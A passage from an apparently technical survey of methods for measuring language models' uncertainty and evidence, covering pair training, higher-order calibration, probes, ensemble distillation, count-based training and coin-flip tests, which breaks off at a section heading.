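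The ratio also gives a bound on fabrication. Let $q$ now be the true probability of $y$, which varies among the inputs that the model treats alike. Its mean is $p(y)$, and its mean square is $p(y)\,p(y \mid y)$, the chance that both answers are $y$. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz),

$$P(q > 0) \;\geq\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[q]^2}{\mathbb{E}[q^2]} = C(y)$$

so the chance that the true process would never produce $y$ is at most $1 - C(y)$. A system that answers only when $C$ is above 0.95 would give such answers less than 5% of the time, provided that its predictions for pairs are calibrated.

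$C$ equals $p(y)$ when a question has one right answer and only one way to write it, because a model that has just been shown the answer should give it a probability of 1. A false birthday with a probability of 90% therefore gets a score of 0.9, the same as without pair training. The method separates ignorance from variety in wording or in acceptable answers, so it can help with a confident wrong prediction only if training on pairs happens to improve $p(y)$ itself.

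Johnson and colleagues tested the score on a language model with 19 million parameters, which they trained to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The training answers were true statements in varied wording, and early digits came up more often than late ones. The model had not learned digit 2,506, and it scored statements about it as follows:

| Statement | Probability | Probability after seeing it | $C$ | Share of the ten digits that fit |
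|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its name is spelled S E V E N | 0.002 | 0.024 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| Its name has five letters | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| It is an even number | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| It is the number six | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.29 | 0.1 |

For the first three statements, $C$ is close to the chance that a random digit would fit, which is the correct value if the model hasn't learned the digit, but for the last one it is almost three times too high. Over the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually a little below $1 - C$, as the bound requires. Filtering by $C$ gave an error rate similar to or lower than filtering by probability or by how many repeated answers agreed in meaning. Some scores were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few malformed answers scored above 10,000. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose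 score is far from 1 in either direction.

They also tested pair training on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs each labeled by more than 50 people. The average gap between the predicted variance and the actual squared error was 0.018 for a network trained on pairs, 0.039 for an ensemble of eight ordinary networks and 0.377 for Sensoy's evidential method. When they made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each image and adding classes, the gap rose to only 0.022 for the pair-trained network but to 0.134 for the ensemble. The ensemble's squared error had almost tripled, but its members' predictions differed no more than before.

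The largest model in the study had 85 million parameters and learned to copy the routes of experts who had to get past a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts could always see the patch, but the model could see it only half the time. When the patch was hidden from the model, filtering by $C$ rejected routes across the lake and kept the ones around it.

### More than two answers

Pairs of outcomes give only the mean and variance of the true probabilities. If coins' chances of heads follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, two tosses of a coin both land heads 30% of the time. The same is true of a mix in which half the coins land heads about 28% of the time and half about 72%. Telling the two groups of coins apart takes at least four tosses of each coin.

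Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the method to any number of answers. Their predictor outputs a mixture, a weighted collection of possible distributions. It is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same mixture, the true distributions occur in the proportions given by its weights. Suppose a model gives each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. If all the scans are ambiguous, the right mixture puts all its weight on 50%. If half the patients clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, it puts half its weight on 0% and half on 100%. With one doctor's opinion per scan, the opinions split evenly in both cases. With two, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and none of the clear ones.

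For a higher-order calibrated predictor, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all inputs with the same prediction. The estimated epistemic uncertainty equals the average divergence of those inputs' true distributions from their mean. Both equalities hold for any data distribution, but only for groups of inputs. A predictor that gave every X-ray the same prediction could satisfy them and still be useless for an individual patient.

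The guarantee improves as the number of labels per input, $k$, increases. If a predictor's distribution over sets of $k$ labels is accurate to within $\epsilon$, then its mixture is accurate to within

$$\epsilon + \frac{|\mathcal{Y}|}{2\sqrt{k}}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible outcomes and the largest possible error is 2. Getting the second term down to 0.1 takes 100 labels per input for two outcomes and 2,500 for ten. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens it takes 250 billion. This is only an upper bound, and in practice far fewer labels may do, but for next-token prediction it guarantees nothing useful.

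Some measures of uncertainty need far fewer labels. With $k$ labels, a predictor can recover the first $k$ moments of the true probabilities (the averages of $q$, $q^2$ and so on). For two outcomes, the Brier entropy $4q(1-q)$ involves only $q$ and $q^2$, so two labels are enough, although the more common Shannon entropy needs more.

Developers can use the method without retraining a model. They group inputs by the model's existing predictions, collect several labels for a sample of inputs from each group, and use those label sets as the group's mixture. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues' formula implies that estimating the mixture to within 0.1 with 95% certainty takes about 1,000 examples per group, with two labels each, when there are two possible outcomes, and about 8,000 when there are ten. They acknowledge that the number could become prohibitive, since it grows roughly as $|\mathcal{Y}|^k$,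 where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of outcomes and $k$ is the number of labels per example.

They tried this on CIFAR-10H with 100 groups. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as the number of labels rose from 1 to 50, and using more than two clearly helped. In three of the most uncertain groups, the estimates were 0.46, 0.47 and 0.50, against true values of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.51. Images with mostly epistemic uncertainty tended to be closely cropped or taken from odd angles, but people could still identify them easily.

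### Finding repeated answers in text

Photographs are a convenient test because researchers can pay more people to label them. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues point out that this isn't always possible with other data. A patient's health outcome, for instance, happens only once.

Training on pairs is difficult with ordinary text. Ten web pages may give the same date of birth because nine copied it from the tenth, so they are not independent answers. A pair-trained model would treat their agreement as evidence that the date is settled. A fact that appears only once in the training text has no second statement to pair it with.

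Developers could instead construct pairs, as Johnson and colleagues did for π, by taking facts from a database and wording each one in two ways. The model would not need a pair for every fact, because it could learn from pairs about some obscure people how much to rely on a hint about others. It might, however, memorise the facts in the pairs and then rely too little on hints when asked about new people. The networks trained on photographs sometimes overfitted in a similar way, and produced negative variances until Johnson and colleagues added a penalty. They hope fine-tuning on pairs will work for large models but did not try it.

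Distillation trains a student model to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Developers can sample the teacher repeatedly to get as many answers to the same question as they want. But the calibration guarantee then applies to the teacher's distribution of answers. A second-order calibrated student would estimate how well it can predict what the teacher will write, so if the teacher repeats a false date, the student can be certain of that date and still be calibrated.

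### A larger model in place of the truth

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable*, Ahdritz and colleagues use a larger model as a substitute for the true distribution. They run a small and a large model on the same text and look for tokens where the small model is uncertain. They count that uncertainty as epistemic if the large model is confident, and as aleatoric if the large model is also uncertain.

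They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict these labels from the small model alone. The model itself stayed frozen. In the main test the small model's entropy was always between 2 and 3 bits, and the large model's was either below about 0.2 bits or also between 2 and 3. The researchers used the same number of tokens from each class and matched the preceding tokens, so that a probe could not succeed just by noticing, say, a full stop. They trained the probes on Wikipedia articles that were newer than the models. The table gives AUROCs:

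| Small and large model | Entropy, Wikipedia | Linear probe, Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The probes worked well even on kinds of text that were not in their training data. For the LLaMA pairs, they did far better than ensembles of 14 fine-tuned output layers, which scored 0.64 and 0.60. Entropy did badly partly because the researchers kept only tokens for which the small model's entropy was nearly the same. The main test is easier than real use because it leaves out intermediate cases. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, with a cut-off at 1 bit, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

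These results show that the activations contain information about whether a better model would be sure of the next word. It is less clear that this information concerns the evidence for a particular fact. The small model was unsure about every test token, so a probe could do well by recognising places that call for one specific answer, such as a year or a surname. That would still help a system decide when to look something up. But the test leaves out confident errors, and it mislabels facts that neither model has learned. If both models spread their probability over many possible dates for someone's birthday, the method counts the uncertainty as aleatoric, even though the person has only one birthday. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that gaps in the large model's knowledge add errors to the labels.

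They also tried a version of the hint test that needs no training. The program puts a likely next token into an earlier copy of the prompt and measures how far the model's entropy falls. This predicted the larger model's confidence with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 for LLaMA models, but 0.53 or 0.54 for Pythia models, no better than entropy. The test also depended on a marker that separates documents. Without it, one LLaMA score fell from 0.68 to 0.56. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related method that adds a model's earlier answers to the prompt and measures how strongly later answers depend on them. Such tests assume that models treat a hint as independent evidence. Pair training would teach them to do so, but an ordinary model may repeat a hint for other reasons, as with the invented President Oliver Trump.

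### Students of an ensemble

When no larger model is available, an ensemble of models can serve as the teacher. Running the whole ensemble for every answer takes a lot of compute, so researchers train a single student model to reproduce both the ensemble's average prediction and how much its members' predictions differ.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (Nemani, Srijith and Kuśmierczyk, 2025) uses a student with a Dirichlet output. One teacher was Mistral 7B with a range of prompts, and the other was a fine-tuned version of the same model with many random variations of its added weights. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities rather than on single outcomes, so $S$ is no longer undetermined. If two members of a teacher group assign probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 to an outcome, the Beta distribution that fits best has a mean of 0.5 and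 a concentration of about 6. If they assign 0.45 and 0.55, the mean is the same but the concentration is about 100. The student therefore learns how much the prompts or weight variations change the prediction, which need not reflect how much text supports it.

The student was 11 to 36 times faster than the group of prompts on four text-classification datasets, and about as accurate. Nemani and colleagues also trained it on Amazon reviews and tested whether it could recognise text from three other datasets as unfamiliar. The epistemic part of its uncertainty separated them from the Amazon reviews with AUROCs of 0.82, 0.90 and 0.95. The entropy of its mean prediction, a first-order score, reached 0.82, 0.96 and 1.00, though the last value is probably inflated because that dataset has ten classes and the Amazon data has two. Giving every input the same concentration improved both accuracy and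 calibration on two of the four datasets, but they report only single runs. As with Chun's added network, the Dirichlet output seems to have improved the mean prediction, while the concentration itself contributed little. Nemani and colleagues did not test open-ended text.

In *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026) trained six students with 3 billion parameters on answers from Llama-3.1-8B, giving them different parts of the data to keep them from becoming alike. They estimate uncertainty by adding the disagreement among the students to the gap between the students' average prediction and the large model's. This estimate was meant to match the disagreement among three copies of the large model with random noise in their weights. Training reduced the error in matching it by 38%, from 0.327 to 0.204.

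The better match did not help detect mistakes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained students detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.785 for students without the training and 0.782 for a method that runs noisy copies of the large model. Training did make the resulting probabilities slightly better calibrated. The method also takes more computation than a single-pass estimate, since it needs six student passes and one pass of a large model. It takes 8% more computation than the noisy copies with students of 3 billion parameters and 42% less with students of 1 billion, though the smaller students have a slightly lower AUROC of 0.778.

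### Errors that the teachers share

If every member of a group puts 90% on "Finland", their disagreement is zero and a perfect student will report no epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of language models' error is hidden in this way. Let $\bar L$ be the members' average loss, $L_{\text{pool}}$ the loss of their pooled prediction, and $E$ the loss that even a perfect model would have. Then

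$$\bar L - E = (\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) + (L_{\text{pool}} - E)$$

The first bracket is the error that comes from disagreement, which pooling removes. The second is the error that remains after pooling, which can't be detected by measuring disagreement.

Both parts shrink as models grow, but the hidden part shrinks faster. For pairs of Qwen models, the fitted curves imply that ten times as many parameters reduce the disagreement by about 24% and the hidden part by about 47%. Disagreement therefore captures a growing share of the total error, although the size of that share depends on an uncertain estimate of $E$. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared disagreement with a probe modelled on the one in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable*. For the larger public models, disagreement better predicted how far a model was from a stronger reference model. This result doesn't overturn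 the earlier scores, which were for picking out tokens on which a large model is nearly certain, but it suggests that those scores may not carry over to estimating the amount of error.

The models in these groups had mostly been trained separately, which is too expensive for most large models. It is cheaper to train one model part of the way and then continue with several copies. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' character-level models, copies that separated halfway through training disagreed about 63% less than independent models did. Pairs of models trained with LoRA, which freezes a model and trains small added matrices, disagreed only a quarter to half as much as copies with all their weights trained from the same late starting point. Adding a penalty for agreement increased the disagreement, but mainly by making the individual models worse.

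This is a problem for the distillation experiments, because all their teachers were variations on one trained model. Changing the prompt or adding noise to the weights doesn't change most of what the model learned, including any false beliefs. Better distillation can't fix this, since the student would only copy the teachers' agreement more exactly.

Sampling many answers from one model has the same weakness, but a student network trained on those samples can partly make up for it. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 questions from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a small student network to predict, from a model's activations, how much the answers would vary in meaning. When a model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the measured variation is zero, but the student can still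 predict some variation if the question resembles others on which the answers varied. On trivia questions, the student's average AUROC for detecting errors was 0.708, against 0.699 for the measured variation. A simple probe trained on labels of which answers were right, with no measure of disagreement, reached 0.771.

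## Training on how often a context was seen

A student model trained on other models can't detect a false belief that they all share. Wang's method, Evidential Next-Token Prediction (ENTOP), instead trains a network to output how often each context occurs in the training text, which a program can count without any teacher model. It is the most direct test so far of whether a language model can learn to track its own evidence.

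### A separate target for the concentration

Wang trained five of the small character-level transformers on *Moby-Dick*, with different random starting weights, and three on *Emma*. Each network summarises its eight characters of context in a vector $h$ of 64 numbers. An ordinary softmax output turns $h$ into the mean $m$, and the second output computes the concentration as $S = \exp(w \cdot h + b)$. The second output has only 65 parameters, the 64 weights in $w$ and the constant $b$.

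The target for the second output is

$$S^*(x) = K\alpha_0 + n(x)$$

where $K$ is the number of symbols, $n(x)$ is the exposure of context $x$, and $\alpha_0$ is 0.1. This is the concentration that Bayes' rule gives an observer who starts with a tenth of an observation for each symbol. *Moby-Dick* has 54 symbols, so a string that occurs once has a target of 6.4 and a string that occurs 100 times has a target of 105.4. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.3, for the gap between $\ln S$ and $\ln S^*$. Because the target itself contains the count, exposure no longer drops out of the optimum.

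To test whether the network learns anything beyond the labels, Wang withheld the counts for 20% of the distinct contexts. The network still learned to predict the next character after these contexts. Most distinct contexts are rare, so the program drew the remaining count labels evenly from different frequency ranges.

### What the count output learned

The table compares several ways of training $S$ on *Moby-Dick*. The correlation with exposure is measured as before. For the last column, Wang paired common contexts with rare ones, choosing pairs where an ordinary network predicted the same character for both with nearly the same top probability and entropy. The column gives the share of pairs in which $S$ was higher for the common context, so guessing gives 50%. Both measures use only contexts whose counts the network never received.

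| Training of $S$ | Accuracy on the next character | Correlation with exposure | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate output, no target | 47.3% | −0.007 | 49% |
| Digamma loss with KL penalty | 38.7% | 0.024 | 51% |
| Digamma loss, KL penalty and count target | 36.9% | 0.051 | 59% |
| Cross-entropy and count target (ENTOP) | 46.7% | 0.173 | 82% |

On *Emma*, ENTOP reached a correlation of 0.211 and ranked 81% of the pairs correctly. So the network learns something from the count target that its probabilities leave out, although the correlation is modest and accuracy falls slightly.

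Adding the count target to the digamma loss hardly helped, probably because that loss and its penalty pull $S$ towards other values. Wang raised the weight of the count target from 0.1 to 10, with a single run at each setting. Accuracy fell from 38% to 29%, and the correlation never exceeded 0.053.

ENTOP did best at recognising strings that had never occurred in training. Its AUROC was 0.759 on *Moby-Dick*, where entropy scored 0.493, and 0.763 on *Emma*. Part of this signal is already present in a network without count training. When Wang measured how far such a network's activations for a string were from the nearest activations for training strings, the AUROC was 0.673. The benefit of the count labels is uncertain, because the two methods scored almost the same in the first version of the paper, at 0.772 and 0.769. Wang then rewrote the code and reran everything, and has not isolated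 what changed the results.

The signal also fades as contexts get longer:

| Context length | Correlation with exposure | AUROC for unseen strings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 characters | 0.304 | 0.935 |
| 8 characters | 0.175 | 0.759 |
| 16 characters | 0.041 | 0.649 |

(These are averages of three runs, so the middle row differs slightly from the five-run figures.) Few strings of 16 characters occur more than once in a novel, which leaves little variation in the counts to learn from. A large language model's context is often thousands of tokens long, and almost every context of that length is unique.

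### Inaccurate counts and undetected errors

$S$ ranked contexts better than it estimated their counts. On withheld contexts from *Moby-Dick*, its typical error was a factor of 1.74, compared with 1.35 for a constant prediction. This comparison favours the constant because it gives every distinct string equal weight, and most strings occur only a few times. The targets for one and two occurrences are 6.4 and 7.4, so a number near 7 is usually close. When Wang gave equal weight to each frequency range, the typical error was a factor of 2.5 for ENTOP and 7.8 for the constant. ENTOP can therefore distinguish very common strings from rare ones, but it is a poor guide to the amount of evidence for a typical string.

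The result for errors is worse. Wang ranked the network's predictions by entropy and by $S$, to see which would be better for deciding what to withhold:

| | AURC, *Moby-Dick* | AURC, *Emma* |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.306 | 0.251 |
| Low concentration | 0.534 | 0.475 |
| Best combination of the two | 0.306 | 0.251 |

A lower AURC is better, and the best combination gave the concentration no weight. A random order would have an average AURC equal to the overall error rate, which was 0.533 on *Moby-Dick* and 0.484 on *Emma*. The learned evidence was therefore useless for finding errors on one novel and nearly useless on the other.

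This is less surprising than it sounds. Almost any letter can follow the very common string "and the ", while the much rarer "xtraordi" is certain to be followed by "n". Most mistakes in predicting characters are aleatoric, meaning that no amount of evidence would prevent them. The experiment does show that exposure can't replace confidence. We can conclude less from it about questions with a single right answer, where a mistake is more likely to be due to a lack of evidence.

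### Common-looking strings

A network could get a correlation of 0.2 by retaining some trace of how often each string appeared in training, or by learning what common strings look like. English spelling makes the second easy, since a string made of frequent letter combinations is usually frequent itself. Wang ran two experiments to separate these explanations.

In one experiment, Wang took 150 passages of 100 characters from *Moby-Dick* and appended eight extra copies of each to the training text. A string that had occurred once then occurred nine times, so the target for $S$ rose from 6.4 to 14.4. A stronger version added 32 copies of each of 40 passages, which raised the target to 38.4, and another used larger batches of count labels. $S$ changed very little compared with its target.

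The other experiment used random strings that occurred 2, 20 or 200 times and had no spelling patterns from which the network could infer their frequency. The network learned the counts it was given almost perfectly. For strings with an even chance between outcomes, its average outputs were about 4.6, 22 and 192, against targets of 4.6, 22.6 and 202.6. For strings whose counts Wang withheld, $S$ did not rise with exposure, although the network had trained on them just as often.

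These results suggest that the network learned which strings look common and kept no usable record of its training history. It also does not seem to have simply copied counts from similar strings. If it had, the correlation should have been higher for withheld strings that shared a longer ending with a labelled one, but it was 0.19 for a shared ending of four characters and 0.16 for seven.

How common a text looks is a poor guide to whether it is fabricated. An invented book title made of ordinary words looks common, and so does a false date of birth in a standard biographical sentence. A model that estimates its evidence from appearance would give a high estimate for both.

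### A second target

Wang also tried a target called contextual consistency, which measures how strongly the training text supports the character that the network predicts. A table of counts for strings of up to eight characters supplies the number. For a context $x_l$ of length $l$, the table gives the next character $y$ the probability

$$q_l(y \mid x) = \frac{c(x_l, y) + T(x_l)\, q_{l-1}(y \mid x)}{n(x_l) + T(x_l)}$$

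where $c(x_l, y)$ is how often $y$ followed the context and $T(x_l)$ is how many different characters followed it. The term $q_{l-1}$ is the estimate from the context without its first character. Suppose the shorter context gives "n" a probability of 0.6, and only "n" ever followed the longer one. If that happened once, the formula gives 1.6/2, or 0.8. If it happened 30 times, it gives 30.6/31, or 0.99. Consistency is thus a first-order probability that already allows for thin evidence, like the rule for coins.

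The two targets, consistency and counts, measure different things. After removing the effects of entropy, top probability and the count, $S$ had a small positive correlation with consistency when the network was trained on consistency (0.080 on *Moby-Dick* and 0.124 on *Emma*), and a slightly negative one when it was trained on counts.

Consistency helped find errors only a little. Combining it with entropy lowered the AURC from 0.297 to 0.295 on *Moby-Dick* and from 0.246 to 0.243 on *Emma*. Looking up the network's prediction directly in the table worked much better, with an AURC of 0.193 on *Emma*. But the table is itself a good language model, with a lower cross-entropy than the network on *Emma* (1.52 against 1.55). Some of the benefit may therefore come from using a second model, as in an ensemble, rather than from measuring evidence.

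### What carries over to large models

None of these networks answered factual questions, so the experiments do not show whether ENTOP would reduce fabrication in a chatbot. The networks are also tiny, with about 108,000 parameters each, calculated from the dimensions Wang gives. A training run made 1.25 million predictions, about as many as *Moby-Dick* has characters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that transformers can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 4 in a two-layer model of this width. At that rate, each network could store less than half a bit per character of the novel, and it also needs this capacity for spelling and grammar. A larger network might have retained more of its history.

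Large models have more capacity but are also trained on far more text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens can store about 0.002 bits per token, so it can't keep a count for every string. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for anyone to determine reliably whether an average passage was in it, let alone how often. Rough counts for people and places would take much less capacity. Storing five bits for each of ten million names would use less than 0.2% of that model's capacity.

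Some large models seem to have rough counts of this kind without being trained to keep them. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products occurred in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models. They asked the models which of two names was more popular. For the model with 32 billion parameters, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.795 with the true counts. This figure overstates how well the model tracks the counts, because half of the names were the rarest in a larger sample and half were the most common. Sorting every name into the correct half and ordering each half at random would give about 0.75. Among the rare names alone, where fabrication is most likely, the correlation was 0.31.

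To judge a date of birth, a model needs to know how often the text connected that person with that date, not just how often the person's name appeared. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tried to estimate both kinds of count from the internals of OLMo-7B. They measured how well a simple linear formula could reproduce the model's step from a subject, such as John Lennon, to an object, such as the Beatles. From these measurements they could predict how often the object occurred in training to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. Their predictions of how often the subject and object occurred together were barely better than always guessing the average. The estimates for a single object could also vary widely with the subject. "Princess Diana" occurred 27,094 times in the training data of another model,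 GPT-J, but the method estimated 5,826 when it started from Prince William and 131 when it started from Prince Harry.

Explicit count labels might improve on this, and producing them is feasible. Mozafari and colleagues indexed all 7.4 trillion tokens in a week on 16 machines.

But even exact counts of text may not reveal many errors. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, counted how often a question's words and phrases appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train the RedPajama models. These counts only weakly predicted whether the model would answer correctly (AUROC about 0.6), and the probability of the answer predicted it better. Classifiers that used both, along with the probability of the question, gained about one percentage point of accuracy on trivia questions. On NQ-Open, a harder set, they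 gained about nine points, from 64% to 73%, but results varied widely between runs. One of the classifiers improved partly by catching answers that consisted only of "Q:", which are formatting failures rather than false beliefs.

### Evidence of what?

Exact counts may have given weak results because they measure evidence poorly, not because evidence is unhelpful. In the NQ-Open questions, 44% of five-token sequences never occur in RedPajama's training text. Even a phrase as ordinary as "asked king to send him" is missing in these tests. A model can know a fact well without ever having seen the wording of the question. A useful count would have to combine different ways of stating the same thing.

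Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* that this choice also matters for programs that search through possible lines of reasoning and favour the ones they have explored least. Standard programs count exact text, so they treat a familiar argument in new words as unexplored. When the researchers instead counted similar internal states of the model together, accuracy on mathematics problems rose by an average of 3.8 percentage points for one model and 2.7 for another, with no other change to the trained models.

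Their counting method, which comes from *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), needs no count labels. Each time a state occurs, the program flips a coin, labels the state +1 or −1, and trains a small output to predict the label. With a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average of all the labels that the state has received. Since the flips $z_i$ are independent,

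$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{n}$$

After one occurrence the squared prediction is 1, and after 100 it is 0.01 on average. A single coin gives a noisy estimate, so the program flips many at once and averages the squares. Wang's theorem about exposure does not rule this out, because it compares contexts whose labels occur in the same proportions, and here the proportions depend on the count. The method could in principle give language models a signal of how often they have seen a context during ordinary training. It would also treat similar states as one, which helps in a search but could be harmful for facts. If the internal states for an obscure chemist and a famous one are alike, the obscure one would get the famous one's count.

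Copied text is a problem for training on pairs, and it also inflates counts. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 news articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Such copies easily mislead models when they appear in a prompt. The model phi4 accepted 21% of false claims about invented people after reading one report and 90% after reading three identical reports from different outlets. Telling phi4 that all three were reprints of the same story made no significant difference, but Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to confirm every claim when told the same thing.

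Copies also complicate Wang's experiment with repeated passages. Pasting a passage into the text eight more times increases exposure but adds no evidence that its claims are true, so a measure of independent support should have stayed the same. ENTOP failed to track its own target, but even a network that tracked the copies perfectly would have failed as a measure of independent support. Even a perfect count of independent statements would not show that a popular myth is false.

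Developers therefore have to decide what should count as evidence before they train a model to report it. String counts take little compute and may be enough to flag unfamiliar text. The number of independent sources that support a fact would be a better target for deciding whether to state it, but nobody can yet count these sources reliably. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A second test, which checks whether a report adds new names, caught most of the reworded articles but only 17% of the reports that journalists had adapted from a shared source.

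## Whether models already hold the weight of their evidence

A model may not need training to count its evidence if the amount of evidence behind a prediction already affects how far that prediction moves when someone adds text to the prompt, as it does for the observer of the two coins.

### What a series of predictions contains

A language model gives a probability to whole sequences of outcomes, by multiplying the probability of each outcome given the ones before it. Suppose these probabilities never depend on the order of the outcomes, so that heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, and likewise for sequences of any length. By a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, there is then exactly one second-order distribution $Q$ for which

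$$P(y_1, \dots, y_N) = \int q_{y_1} q_{y_2} \cdots q_{y_N}\, dQ(q) \quad \text{for every } N$$

Here $q$ is a possible first-order distribution, and $q_y$ is the probability it gives to outcome $y$. The model then predicts exactly like an observer who starts from the belief $Q$ and updates it by Bayes' rule. Training on pairs applies this argument to only two outcomes, which fix the mean and variance of $Q$, while longer sequences fix the rest of $Q$.

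If $Q$ is a Beta distribution, a single update is enough to find its concentration. Let $p$ be the probability of heads now and $p'$ the probability after one more head. Then

$$S = \frac{1 - p'}{p' - p}$$

The evidence weight is 0.4/0.1, or 4, for the barely tested coin, where $p$ is 0.5 and $p'$ is 0.6, and 42 for the other coin. A network with an ordinary softmax output can therefore represent the evidence weight, even though no single output contains it.

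Models break the condition about order, at least in tests with coin flips. Li and colleagues wrote out a hundred flips as one sentence, with different rates of heads in the first fifty and the last fifty. An ideal observer would give both halves equal influence. In three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the last fifty flips had much more influence on the next prediction. The difference in influence between the halves was 0.85, 1.02 and 0.66, on a scale where 0 is correct and 1 means following only the last fifty. No second-order distribution can reproduce such predictions exactly. A rough measure of weight could still be useful, and most of the study is an attempt to obtain one.

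### How many tosses is a belief worth?

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Each prompt described a coin with an unknown but fixed chance of heads and then gave some evidence about it. In one version this was a record, which listed the tosses in order. In another it was a summary, which stated only the number of heads and tails. For an ideal observer the two are the same evidence. The researchers then added 16 new tosses, of which either a quarter or three quarters were heads, and asked for an estimate. They fitted the answers with a straight-line formula:

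$$p_{\text{after}} = c + a\,\pi + S\,\kappa$$

In this formula, $\pi$ is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ the proportion in the new tosses. The slope $a$ measures how much influence the old evidence still has, $S$ measures the influence of the new tosses, and $c$ is a constant. With $m$ new tosses, the weight of the old belief is

$$w = m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

(In these two formulas, $S$ is not the concentration and $m$ is not a mean.) An ideal observer with a uniform prior who has seen 64 tosses and then 16 more has $a = 64/82$ and $S = 16/82$, so $w$ is 64, which correctly matches the first set of tosses. Models commonly distort their estimates by pulling them all towards 50%, but this shrinks both slopes by the same factor, so the ratio of the slopes, and therefore $w$, stays the same.

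The table gives the measured weight of 64 tosses in five of the models. The researchers asked either for the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or for the probability of heads on the next toss.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
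| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |
| Ideal observer | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The nine models gave the 64 tosses as much weight as 20 to 53 new ones when the tosses were presented as a record, and as much as 9 to 151 when they were presented as a summary. Larger models did no better. The average error was a factor of 2.1 for the six models with up to 32 billion parameters and 2.5 for the three with more than 100 billion. When asked about the next toss, the three largest models gave a record and a summary about the same weight, but much too little in both cases. After the new tosses, they kept 50% to 65% of the old proportion of heads, while an ideal observer would keep 78%.

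The models' answers did not reveal these differences. Li and colleagues also paired records and summaries of 64 tosses for which a model gave nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate after a summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the estimate after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate after a record moved 2.5 times as far as the estimate after a summary. The two estimates moved by the same amount only in Qwen3-32B.

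Layout mattered too. When the 16 new tosses began on a new line, Llama-3.1-8B's prediction for the next toss responded to them with a slope of 0.36. When the same tosses continued the line of the old record, the slope was 0. An ideal observer's slope would be 0.20 in both cases.

The results also depended on how the researchers read the prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the proportion of heads in a record of 64 tosses had a strong effect on the probability of "H" as the next token (a slope of 0.74, where 1 would follow the record exactly). It had almost no effect on the model's stated estimate for the next 100 tosses (0.02). When the prompt instead said that a source had reported the coin's chance of heads, the stated estimate followed the report and the next-token probability was unaffected. Anyone measuring this model's evidence weight therefore has to choose between two readings that differ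 even in the prediction they give.

### Counting in writing

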